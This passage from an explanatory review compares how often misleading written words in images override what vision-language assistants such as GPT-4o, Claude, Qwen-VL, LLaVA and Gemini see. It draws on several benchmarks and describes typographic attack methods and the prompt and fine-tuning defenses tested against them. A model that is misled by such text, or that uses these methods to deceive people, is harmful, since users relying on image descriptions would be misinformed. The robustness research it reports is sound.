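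The researchers then added "unaffected by typographic texts" to each of the three prompts. This barely changed the weakest one, where the gap went from 31.6 to 30.1 points. It helped more with the other two, where the gap fell to 15.7 and 13.9 points. The abstract of *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* uses that last figure to report the overall improvement, from 42.07 to 13.90 points.

On objects, the best combination left a gap of about 11 points, compared with 62 under the plain instruction, and LLaVA's override rate fell from 64 to about 13 percent. On everyday knowledge, the gap narrowed from 41 to 20 points, but about 6 points of that came from a drop in the score on clean images, from 88.3 to 81.9 percent. Counting improved both on clean images and on those with a printed number, so the description seems to have helped LLaVA both count and resist the printed number.

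Simply asking a model to ignore the text also helped somewhat. In their earlier version, Cheng and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 that it was a cautious image analyst and that "the text in the image will not influence your answer". Its accuracy on conflict images rose from 35.6 to 62.0 percent on objects, but by only 5 to 9 points on the other three tasks. Asking it to reason step by step and give its rationale worked better and brought accuracy on objects to 80.8 percent.

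Westerhoff and colleagues later found that a warning about typographic attacks hardly changed their results, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. The two studies used different wording and different images, with printed words in one and handwritten notes in the other. LLaVA-1.5 also started with such a low score on TypoD's objects that almost any instruction to focus on the picture could have helped.

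## How do GPT-4o, Claude, Llama, Gemma and LLaVA compare on the same photographs?

The look of the lettering can change an override rate by tens of percentage points, so a fair comparison has to show every assistant the same images. Westerhoff and colleagues showed twelve assistants the same 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes. GPT-4o answered with the written word for about 3 percent of the photographs, compared with about 60 percent for a small LLaVA model. The newest assistant tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the results cover an earlier generation of products.

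### The photographs

Nine people took the photographs with nine smartphones, in homes, in shops and near roads. For each photograph, they wrote an English word on a sticky note and placed it next to an unrelated object. The objects have 660 different labels, 437 of which occur only once. The 206 different words repeat more often, with "knife" on 24 notes, "truck" on 23 and "lion" on 20. The researchers also included traffic terms, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", because mistakes about them could be dangerous in self-driving cars.

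Older collections of real photographs with misleading words cover fewer objects and words. The largest, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words. Materzyńska and colleagues' collection, made for their work on CLIP, has 180 photographs, 20 objects and 8 words. With so few words, a single word that is very misleading or very easy to dismiss can noticeably shift the average.

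Each sticky-note photograph exists in three versions. The first is the original. For the second, the clean image, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving a blank note. For the third, they put the same word back in Roboto, a plain computer typeface, and matched the colour of the original ink. The scene is the same in all three, so any consistent difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

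As with the clock and the taxi, the assistants were asked to choose between two options for each photograph: the object and the written word. The researchers randomized the order of the options so that an assistant could not gain or lose by favouring one letter. Fewer than 1 percent of replies did not fit the format, so these add less than a percentage point of uncertainty to the override rates.

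### The results for each assistant

The table lists all twelve assistants from most to least accurate on handwritten words. All values are percentages, and "B" stands for billions of parameters. GPT-4o mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are families of downloadable models.

| Assistant | Accuracy, note covered | Accuracy, handwritten word | Accuracy, typed word | Override rate, handwritten | Override rate, typed |
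|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23 | 88.12 | 87.18 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40 | 84.68 | 87.09 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 83.65 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88 | 71.01 | 74.65 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
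| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 | 64.80 | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 55.42 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 64.80 | 48.0 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.09 | 39.50 | 44.04 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

Westerhoff and colleagues mention eleven assistants in their text, but the correct number is twelve, since 99 of their 111 models are CLIP-type and the rest are assistants.

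GPT-4o chose the wrong option for about 6 of the 1,162 clean images and about 37 of the conflict images, which have a handwritten word, so the word caused most of those 37 errors. The same is true of the weaker assistants. LLaVA-Llama3 8B, a LLaVA model built on Meta's Llama 3, made about 22 errors on clean images and about 700 on conflict images. It is the only one of the twelve assistants that chose the word more often than the object.

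Claude Sonnet 4 followed the word almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The difference was 5.7 points, and sampling error could account for only about 2. Claude's rate was also 3.0 points higher than Llama 4 Scout's, but that difference is less certain because its margin of error is about 2.5 points. LLaVA-1.6 34B and GPT-4o mini are effectively tied, differing by only two photographs. So are LLaVA-1.6 7B, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA-1.6 13B, which are all within half a point of each other.

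The model families are hard to rank on this evidence because models within a family differ so much. LLaVA's override rates run from 15 to 61 percent, Gemma's from 18 to 48 percent and Llama's from 12 to 29 percent. The best LLaVA model matches GPT-4o mini and has a lower rate than all three Gemma models. The table includes only one Claude model, so it can't show whether other Claude models of the time were equally resistant.

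The four LLaVA models all use the same vision encoder, from OpenAI's CLIP. Used alone as a CLIP-type model, that encoder picked the right caption for only 34 percent of the conflict images. The shared encoder can't explain why one LLaVA model follows the written word four times as often as another. The four models do differ in the size and type of their language model. The largest model did best in the LLaVA, Gemma and GPT-4o groups, although Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B. Giving a small LLaVA model an encoder that was more resistant to written text when used alone did not help.

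The researchers describe Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini as both losing about 15 points of accuracy, but their table shows that Scout lost 11.1 points and GPT-4o mini lost 14.7.

### Do the results hold on other people's photographs?

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested the same assistants on two older image collections and got similar results. On RTA-100, GPT-4o was right on 96.7 percent of the images, Llama 4 Scout on 86.2 percent, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B on 68.4 percent and LLaVA-Llama3 8B on 41.8 percent. Each score is within 3 percentage points of the same assistant's accuracy on the handwritten sticky notes, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on the habits of the nine photographers.

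The other collection, PAINT, has only 110 images, so each image changes a model's score by almost one percentage point. GPT-4o got all but one right. Gemma 3 12B came last with 44.5 percent, just below LLaVA-Llama3 8B at 48.6 percent, but that gap is too small to mean much on so few images. The larger gap is more informative. GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and LLaVA-1.6 34B all scored around 90 percent, while the small LLaVA and Gemma models scored around 50.

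### Typed words as a stand-in for handwriting

Most studies of misleading text add the words by computer because that is much quicker than writing notes and photographing them. The typed sticky notes help show whether the results of those studies apply to real writing.

Across the twelve assistants, the mean override rate was similar for handwritten words (28.0 percent) and typed words (25.6 percent). For ten of the twelve, the two rates were within 5 points of each other. The assistants also ranked in nearly the same order, with the same top three and LLaVA-Llama3 8B last both times.

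The averages could be similar even if the errors were on quite different photographs. To check this, Westerhoff and colleagues counted how often each assistant gave the same kind of answer to both versions of a photograph. The next table shows the average number of photographs in each group.

| | Chose the object when the word was typed | Chose the word when it was typed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the object when the word was handwritten | 741 | 96 |
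| Chose the word when it was handwritten | 124 | 201 |

The answers to the handwritten and typed versions agreed for 942 of the 1,162 photographs, or 81 percent. Much of this agreement comes from photographs where neither version misled any model. The errors overlapped less. The handwritten word overrode the visual evidence in 325 photographs, and the typed word also did so in 201 of them, or 62 percent.

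The overlap is still much larger than chance would produce. Suppose that an assistant's errors with typed words had nothing to do with its errors with handwritten ones. Its expected number of shared errors would then be:

shared errors = 1,162 × handwritten override rate × typed override rate

Averaged over the twelve assistants, this comes to about 114 photographs, compared with the 201 that the researchers found. Some combinations of object and word are evidently more misleading than others, regardless of the lettering. But the lettering, or inconsistency in the assistants' answers, determines the outcome in many individual cases.

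The overlap also helps show whether the assistants followed the words or only became confused, which accuracy alone can't settle. An assistant that guessed whenever writing confused it would be right half the time on a second attempt at the same photograph, so no more than about half of its handwritten errors would recur with typed words. In fact, 62 percent recurred, and the share would stay above half even without LLaVA-Llama3 8B. A habit of guessing the same letter could also raise the share, but only if the options came in the same order both times. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the high override rates of assistants such as LLaVA-1.6 13B, whose accuracy never fell far enough below 50 percent to rule out guessing directly.

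Two results for Gemma 3 12B fit the general pattern less well. It followed 48 percent of handwritten words but only 35 percent of typed ones, for unclear reasons. Its accuracy on typed words also matches Gemma 3 4B's to the second decimal place. This is probably a coincidence rather than a copying error, because the average accuracy across the table agrees with the counts of shared errors, and a mistake of more than a point or two would have made them disagree.

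GPT-4o is the other exception, and it matters more when comparing the strongest assistants. Its override rate rose from 3.2 to 5.4 percent when the words were typed, or from about 37 photographs to about 63. The change is small in percentage points, but typed words misled GPT-4o 70 percent more often. For an assistant with so few errors, a test with typed words can rank it correctly and still give a very inaccurate override rate.

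Typed words are a worse substitute for handwritten ones in tests of CLIP-type models, because they mislead these models more. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 such models, and accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. Among the models that were good at recognising the objects, 95 percent of the photographs that misled a model with handwritten words also misled it with typed ones, and the typed words misled it on many more. Among assistants, eight did better with typed words than with handwritten ones, and four did worse.

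Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is a reliable proxy for real text, but their comparison shows only that a computer typeface can replace handwriting without changing the average result much. They changed the lettering but left each word on its note, beside the object and in the original ink colour. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a word printed straight across a picture has the same effect as a note beside the object.

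LLaVA-1.5 gives some idea of how much that could matter, because both research groups tested it. In a separate experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version followed 45 percent of the handwritten words and 48 percent of the typed ones. Cheng and colleagues found an override rate of 64 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version when they printed words on photographs of objects. The tests used different model sizes and photographs, and Cheng and colleagues had also chosen especially misleading lettering. Words on sticky notes are usually less prominent. Westerhoff and colleagues also recorded the note's area in every photograph and found that CLIP-type models became less accurate as the note took up more of the picture.

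### A warning in the prompt

Westerhoff and colleagues tried adding the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but it had little effect. On the project's web page, BLISS e.V., the Berlin association to which most of the researchers belong, calls this kind of prompting ineffective but does not rule out that another prompt would work.

This was fairly weak help. The sentence uses a technical term that a small model may not connect with a sticky note. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, which ruled out describing the picture first, the step that helped LLaVA-1.5 most in Cheng and colleagues' test. The result is good evidence that a user can't fix the problem with a brief warning, but we can learn little from it about prompts that let the assistant reason through the image.

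### Reasons the rates could be too low or too high

The written words are unrelated to the objects, which probably makes the override rates lower than they would be for realistic mislabelling. A wrong label on a spice jar normally names another spice. In Qraitem and colleagues' test, similar class names lowered GPT-4V's accuracy far more than random ones did. GPT-4o's 3 percent rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a jar of cumin labelled "coriander".

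Some of the words are also implausible answers. The question asks for an "entity", but 20 of the notes read "slow", and others read "wet", "merge" or "yield". An assistant could reject these on grammar alone. The published word list also contains "curtaxin", "mountaxin" and "staxirs", evidently because somebody replaced "tai" with "taxi" in "curtain", "mountain" and "stairs". If those spellings appeared among the answer options, the options did not match the notes, though this would affect only a few photographs.

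Some of the objects, including shampoo, toothpaste, detergent and pasta, probably have packaging that names the product. In those photographs the assistant sees the right answer on the package and a contradicting word on the sticky note, and covering the note removes only the contradicting word. The package text would also lower the override rate compared with objects that carry no text, though it makes the photographs more like a real kitchen or shop.

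The forced choice probably has the opposite effect, because listing the written word as an option draws attention to it. Someone who uploads a photograph and asks what it shows gives no such hint. Westerhoff and colleagues used the same format throughout, so their test doesn't measure how the two options affect GPT-4o or Claude. They suggest testing other languages, since every note is in English.

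The test also never asks the assistant to read the note, so an assistant that reads poorly could appear to resist the text. The researchers reduced every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, which makes handwriting on a small note harder to read. Poor reading is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's low error rate, because its errors remained rare when the words were in clear type, but small differences between the other assistants could partly reflect how well each one reads.

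### Were the open models at a disadvantage?

Westerhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude through the companies' online services and ran LLaVA, Gemma and Llama themselves with Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. People often compress such models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make answers slightly worse. The researchers don't give the models' precision, but they name their hardware, which allows a reasonable guess.

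At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes:

90 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 180 gigabytes

The researchers ran Llama 3.2 Vision 90B on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the full model. They ran LLaVA-1.6 34B and Gemma 3 27B on a card with 40 gigabytes, but the full models would need 68 and 54 gigabytes. They probably used compressed versions of all three, though the computer may instead have kept part of each model in its slower main memory. The other, smaller models would have fit uncompressed, but Ollama may have supplied compressed versions of those too.

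Compression could weaken both reading and object recognition, which would push the override rate in opposite directions, so its net effect is uncertain. Every open model was at least 97 percent accurate on the clean images, so compression can't have damaged object recognition much. It also seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between GPT-4o and the small LLaVA models, but it could matter for closer comparisons, such as the 3-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Scout.

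It is harder to establish why GPT-4o and Claude did better. Westerhoff and colleagues describe these models as "presumably much larger", but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed their sizes. The companies could also have used better encoders or trained the models on images with misleading text, and the table doesn't show which of these factors mattered. It also includes no Gemini or Qwen-VL model, so it can't be used to rank either family.

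## How do Qwen-VL and Gemini models fare, and can they still read when asked?

In tests, small models from Alibaba's Qwen-VL family picked a wrong object for about a quarter to a third of photographs of everyday scenes that had a contradicting word printed on them. The models still read text in the scenes well when asked to. There is less evidence on Google's Gemini. The broadest test covers Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and mixes questions about objects with many other kinds of question.

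### How RIO-Bench works

Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench (short for "read or ignore") from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the writing in them. The photographs come from Open Images, a larger collection with labels for the objects in each picture, which allowed questions about either the objects or the text in the same scene. The team also made copies of each photograph with misleading text added, giving four combinations of question type and photograph version. The assistant should ignore the added text when asked about objects, but when asked about text it has to read the correct text, even if misleading text is present.

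The test uses 3,166 photographs. The multiple-choice object question is "Which object is present in the image?" Its four options are the true class and three classes missing from the picture's labels, and the added word is always one of those three. An open version asks what objects are visible. The text questions are all open and come from TextVQA. Ten people answered each one, and an assistant's credit depends on how many of them gave the same answer it did.

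The researchers chose wrong words at three distances from the true class in the Open Images class tree. A close word has the same parent as the true class. If the object is a traffic sign, "fire hydrant" is a close word because both are street items. A medium word, such as "house", shares only a grandparent with the true class, and a distant word, such as "boy", shares only a higher ancestor. The letters are 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight bright colours, at a random spot that doesn't cover existing text.

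For the text questions, a language model wrote a short phrase that contradicts the right answer. The researchers placed it some distance from the text the assistant had to read, because a phrase right beside that text might confuse people too. In one example, when asked which American football team a stadium belongs to, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered "packers" for the original photograph, but "vikings" after the researchers added a misleading phrase.

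Clean images in RIO-Bench still contain writing, because every photograph comes from a collection focused on text. Some of that writing, often on packaging, names the object, which could help the assistants. Some labels are also wrong, such as "surfboard" among the true classes for a photograph of a bottle. But the assistants chose the expected option for 92 to 97 percent of clean images, so bad labels can't have affected many of the multiple-choice questions.

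### Results in the four conditions

The table shows results for the models as released, averaged over the distances of the added text. The multiple-choice and text scores are percentages. The open object score is the share of answers that match a true class minus the share that match the written word, so it isn't an accuracy score. SmolVLM-2B is a very small open model.

| Assistant | Objects, multiple choice: clean | Objects, multiple choice: conflict | Objects, open: clean | Objects, open: conflict | Text: clean | Text: misleading phrase |
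|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 35.3 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 26.0 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 58.7 | 29.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 95.5 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 13.0 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 31.9 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

With four options, these accuracies don't give an exact override rate, but they do give a fairly narrow range. The rate can't exceed the share of wrong answers on conflict images. If the added word doesn't also lead the assistant to pick other wrong options, the rate can't be lower than the accuracy drop either:

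accuracy drop ≤ override rate ≤ 100 percent − accuracy on conflict images

This gives 31 to 34 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 24 to 28 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. The ranges are 20 to 26 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 24 to 32 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 36 to 41 percent for Llama-3.2-11B and 41 to 49 percent for SmolVLM-2B.

Sampling error on 3,166 photographs is less than 2 points either way. That is too small to explain the 6.5-point gap between the two Qwen models, but Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B score too close together to rank.

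Misleading text did much less harm when the question was about text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 31 points on questions about objects but only 6.5 on questions about text, and no assistant lost more than 9.3 points on the latter. The assistants were apparently much better at choosing between two pieces of writing than at ignoring writing altogether. The distance between the added phrase and the right text probably made that choice easier.

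The assistants rank differently on the open object questions. SmolVLM-2B did worst on multiple choice but came third on the open questions, where Llama-3.2-11B did worst by a wide margin. Open questions encourage assistants to list several things, and an answer that names both the real object and the written word scores zero. Some of the difference between the formats could therefore come from how many things an assistant tends to list.

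### Close and distant words

The next table separates the scores on conflict images by the distance of the wrong word. The four options stay the same at every distance, and only the printed word changes.

| Assistant | Multiple choice: distant | Multiple choice: medium | Multiple choice: close | Open: distant | Open: medium | Open: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.9 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 39.1 | 24.9 |
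| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.2 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 35.3 | 28.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 74.2 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 33.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 63.4 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 56.0 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 38.9 | 35.5 | 21.3 |

Close words misled every assistant more than distant ones did, as similar class names did in Qraitem and colleagues' test. On multiple choice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 13.5 points lower with close words than with distant ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 10.6 points lower. The gap was only about 4 points for the two LLaVA models. An assistant that weighs the word against the picture should be sensitive to this difference, because the picture is stronger evidence against "boy" than against "fire hydrant". LLaVA may weigh the two less, or it may be missing many of the words.

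The scoring rule partly explains the steeper falls on the open questions, since even the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that the researchers trained to resist misleading text scored about 16 points lower with close words than with distant ones. Without that training, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 17 points, and the rule could explain almost all of that drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 21 and 23 points, so close words probably did mislead them more than distant ones.

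### Good judgement or poor reading?

LLaVA-1.5-7B and the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B score about the same on questions about objects with a contradicting word, at 73.7 and 72.4 percent. On questions about the text, LLaVA scores 49.5 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 84.0. Some of LLaVA's apparent resistance to the contradicting words may therefore be poor reading.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a word can change the answer only if the assistant reads it:

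relative loss = share of added words it reads × share of those words it follows

If an assistant reads every added word, the share it follows equals its relative loss. If it reads the added words only as well as it answers the text questions, the share equals its relative loss divided by its text score. The table gives both estimates in percent.

| Assistant | Share followed if it reads every word | Share followed if it reads as well as its text score |
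|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 38 | 58 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 44 | 61 |

The true values probably lie between the two columns. Many TextVQA questions require finding the right piece of text as well as reading it, while the added words are in bright colours and also appear among the options. In both columns, Qwen3-VL-8B follows fewer of the words it reads than Llama-3.2-11B or SmolVLM-2B does, and it reads better than both. Its ranking against the LLaVA models is unclear, but asking each assistant to transcribe the added word would settle it.

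Another result from the same paper suggests that the LLaVA models are easier to mislead. Waseda and colleagues ran four of the assistants on TypoD, Cheng and colleagues' two-option test. On the object photographs, the override rate was 14.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 30.1 percent for Llama-3.2-11B, 48.1 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 55.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did far better than LLaVA-1.5-7B on this test but worse on RIO-Bench.

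The lettering may explain part of the reversal. Cheng and colleagues had chosen lettering that misled LLaVA-1.5, so LLaVA could evidently read those words. RIO-Bench places its words at random over scenes that already contain writing, where LLaVA probably misses more of them than Qwen does. TypoD may also make Qwen look slightly more robust than it is, since nobody tuned its lettering to mislead a Qwen model. Its words are also random, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is especially sensitive to how close the word is to the correct answer.

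### Resisting words without losing the ability to read

Prompting an assistant to ignore text in an image should make it better at recognising objects but worse at reading. Waseda and colleagues tried a two-step prompt that asks for a detailed visual description before the answer, which had helped LLaVA-1.5 in a study by Cheng and colleagues. They say the prompt tells the assistant to ignore all text, but the wording they print mentions only features such as colours, shapes and composition.

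With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on conflict images rose from 65.9 to 76.1 percent on the multiple-choice object questions. But its score fell from 84.6 to 71.4 percent on clean text questions, and from 94.4 to 56.7 percent on questions about scanned documents. A user who photographs an invoice would therefore be worse off if this prompt were the default.

The other assistants don't all show the same trade-off, so the prompt's effect on one evidently doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 72.4 to 64.0 percent on objects and from 84.0 to 72.1 percent on text, while Llama-3.2-11B rose from 59.2 to 73.8 percent on objects and from 65.5 to 70.0 percent on text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which should have improved if the earlier result carried over, lost 2 points on objects, while the 13-billion-parameter version gained 10.

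Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both kinds of question worked much better. It raised the model's accuracy on conflict images to 98.5 percent and left its reading score almost unchanged at 84.3.

### More rates for Qwen-VL and its open rivals

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* tests seven more recent open assistants on RIO-Bench's multiple-choice object questions. The table shows the unmodified models' accuracy on conflict images, in percent. InternVL is another family of open assistants. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

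| Assistant | Distant word | Medium word | Close word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.3 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 | 71.2 | 64.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.9 | 60.8 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 57.0 | 55.7 | 46.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.9 | 48.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |

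Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 70.1 percent here and 72.4 percent in Waseda and colleagues' results, so differences of 2 or 3 points between the two tables mean little. But all three Qwen3-VL models scored at least 14 points higher than either Gemma 3 model. Poor object recognition is unlikely to explain that gap, since both Gemma models were at least 97 percent accurate on the clean sticky-note photographs, though RIO-Bench's scenes are busier.

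*QuISE* gives an indication of how Qwen2.5-VL-7B handles sticky notes. It tested the model on 1,810 images, a little over half from Westerhoff and colleagues' collection and the rest with misleading text designed to blend into the scene. Replacing the misleading text with words unrelated to the picture or the question raised the model's accuracy by 8.4 points, nearly to its level on clean images. The misleading text had therefore lowered accuracy by slightly more than 8 points.

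Accuracy fell much more on a different sample of 600 images, a third of which carried text made with Qraitem and colleagues' methods. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, a later LLaVA model, averaged 88.9 percent accuracy on clean images and 57.1 percent on images with misleading text. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 64.6 percent. Changing the text's meaning or removing the text raised it to 86.6 percent. Both models could apparently still read much of the degraded text, and its meaning caused most of the loss in accuracy.

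### Gemini 1.5 Pro in a mixed test

In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave 26 assistants many reliability and safety tests. One test compares about 28,000 questions on clean images with about 26,000 on images with misleading text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 77.8 to 61.1 out of 100, a relative loss of 22 percent. GPT-4o fell from 75.7 to 56.3, a loss of 26 percent, and Qwen-VL-Chat, an early Qwen assistant, fell from 62.2 to 51.9, a loss of 16 percent.

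These figures come from a mixed test, so they aren't override rates for objects. The clean questions cover 20 topics, including landmarks, films, celebrities, people's ages and artistic styles, and come in true-or-false, multiple-choice and open formats. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question doesn't show that the assistant named the written word. The version with misleading text also covers only 19 of the 20 topics, so the two scores don't come from quite the same questions. GPT-4o lost less than 3 percent of its right answers on the sticky notes, which shows that the loss in a mixed test can differ greatly from the rate on plain objects.

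Small losses are again ambiguous without a separate reading test. mPLUG-Owl2, an older open assistant, lost only 1.2 points, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most robust of the 26. One version of MiniGPT-4 scored 1.3 points higher with misleading text, up from a clean score of only 41. GLM-4V-9B had the best clean score, 82.1, and lost 30 points.

### Pictures made of letters

*Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) also tested Gemini, along with other assistants, on ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The researchers drew 100 negative words, such as "BAD" and "FOOL", in large letters made of small characters. They made seven versions of each word, filling the large letters with solid blocks, symbols, digits, capital letters, positive words, emojis or lines of cheerful poetry. The assistants had to judge the image's emotional tone as positive, negative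 or neutral, and only "negative" counted as correct because that is the tone of the large word.

The table gives the percent accuracy for five of the seven versions. The paper calls its Qwen model Qwen2-VL in some places and Qwen2.5-VL in others.

| Assistant | Solid blocks | Symbols | Capital letters | Positive words | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
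| Qwen-VL 72B | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's results are the clearest. It recognised every large word made of symbols, so it could see the shapes, but it recognised none made of positive words or poetry. It gave the answer "positive" for 80 percent of the images made of positive words and 84 percent of those made of poetry. These are in effect override rates, far above its 3 percent on sticky notes.

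Gemini, Qwen, Claude and Llama probably couldn't read the large word unless its strokes were nearly solid, which left them only the small words to answer from. They also scored zero when the large letters were made of symbols such as "$" and "#", which have no emotional meaning. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that all five models put text before vision therefore doesn't follow for these four.

Telling GPT-4o not to use text recognition made no difference, but making the small text harder to read helped. In a trial with 20 of the words, its accuracy on the poetry version rose from zero at 1,200 by 600 pixels to 90 percent at 400 by 200, a size at which people also struggle to read the small characters.

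The large shape in this test is a word, so the conflict is between large and small writing. This is very different from a clock beside a note, so a zero here is weak evidence of how Gemini would handle the clock.

### Later Gemini models

A brief search found no figures on how often a written word overrides the pictured object for Gemini 2.5 or any later Gemini model. The closest result comes from a test with two competing texts. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one text in thin, sharp outlines lies on top of another in soft shading. People read the outlined text correctly in 99.7 percent of the images and the shaded text in 96.3 percent.

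Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read the outlined text exactly in 93 to 96 percent of the images, but the shaded text in less than 1 percent. They did no better with the shaded text when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find each one. They usually reported a second text, but it was almost always wrong. The GPT and Claude models in the test also read no more than 1 percent of the shaded texts. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels made the outlines disappear, and both Gemini models then read at least 98 percent of the shaded texts.

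This result offers another explanation for the ASCII-art failures. Both layers here are text, so a preference for words over pictures can't explain why the models report only one of them. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models may prioritize sharp detail when sharp and blurred shapes overlap. In the ASCII art, the small characters are the sharp detail and the large word is the coarse shape, so the same tendency would produce the same errors. It would matter less for a clock beside a sticky note, where the object and the word are both in focus and don't overlap.

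## Does the rate depend on what the question is about?

An assistant that ignores written words on one kind of question may follow them on another. Averaged over many models, replacing a matching word with a contradicting one lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points on questions about objects and about 41 on questions about moods, styles and similar attributes. On questions about the colour of printed words, results range from almost no effect to complete failure, with one model never naming the ink colour. Much of that range comes from which models were tested and how the question was worded.

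### Pictures that differ only in the word

The figures for objects and attributes come from Wang and colleagues, who tested 47 models with words that matched or contradicted the picture. Most of their questions use realistic pictures. In 3,104 of these, a written word competes with an object, and in another 1,170 it competes with an attribute, such as a shape, the style of a scene or the emotion on a face. A further 136 questions use misleading scenery instead of text, such as mountains around a dolphin. The ASCII art comes from a different team.

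The remaining questions adapt two laboratory tasks from psychology. One uses coloured words, and the other asks for the middle symbol in a row where the other symbols are distractors. The researchers report a total of 4,410 tasks, but the realistic questions alone add up to that number, and the laboratory tasks add 2,732 more.

An image generator made some of the object pictures. It put the label on the object's surface and changed only the name between the two versions. For the other pictures, the researchers laid a word or sentence over a photograph or put a sentence underneath. In the generated pictures, the false name usually came from the same broad category as the object. Close words were more misleading than random ones in Waseda and colleagues' test, so these false names probably were too.

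One person checked each item, and another answered its question without seeing the first person's answer. So people can answer these questions, though the researchers don't report how often the reviewers disagreed.

### Objects and attributes

The table shows average accuracy on the simpler version of the tasks. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

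| Question and text | Matching | Contradicting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, word over the photograph | 97.7 | 81.3 | 16.4 |
| Object, sentence over the photograph | 97.7 | 82.5 | 15.2 |
| Object, sentence below the photograph | 97.6 | 81.0 | 16.6 |
| Object, sentence on the object's surface | 86.4 | 85.1 | 1.3 |
| Attribute | 97.1 | 56.2 | 40.9 |
| Ink colour of a printed word | 96.8 | 93.1 | 3.7 |
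| Printed word in coloured ink | 95.3 | 93.8 | 1.5 |

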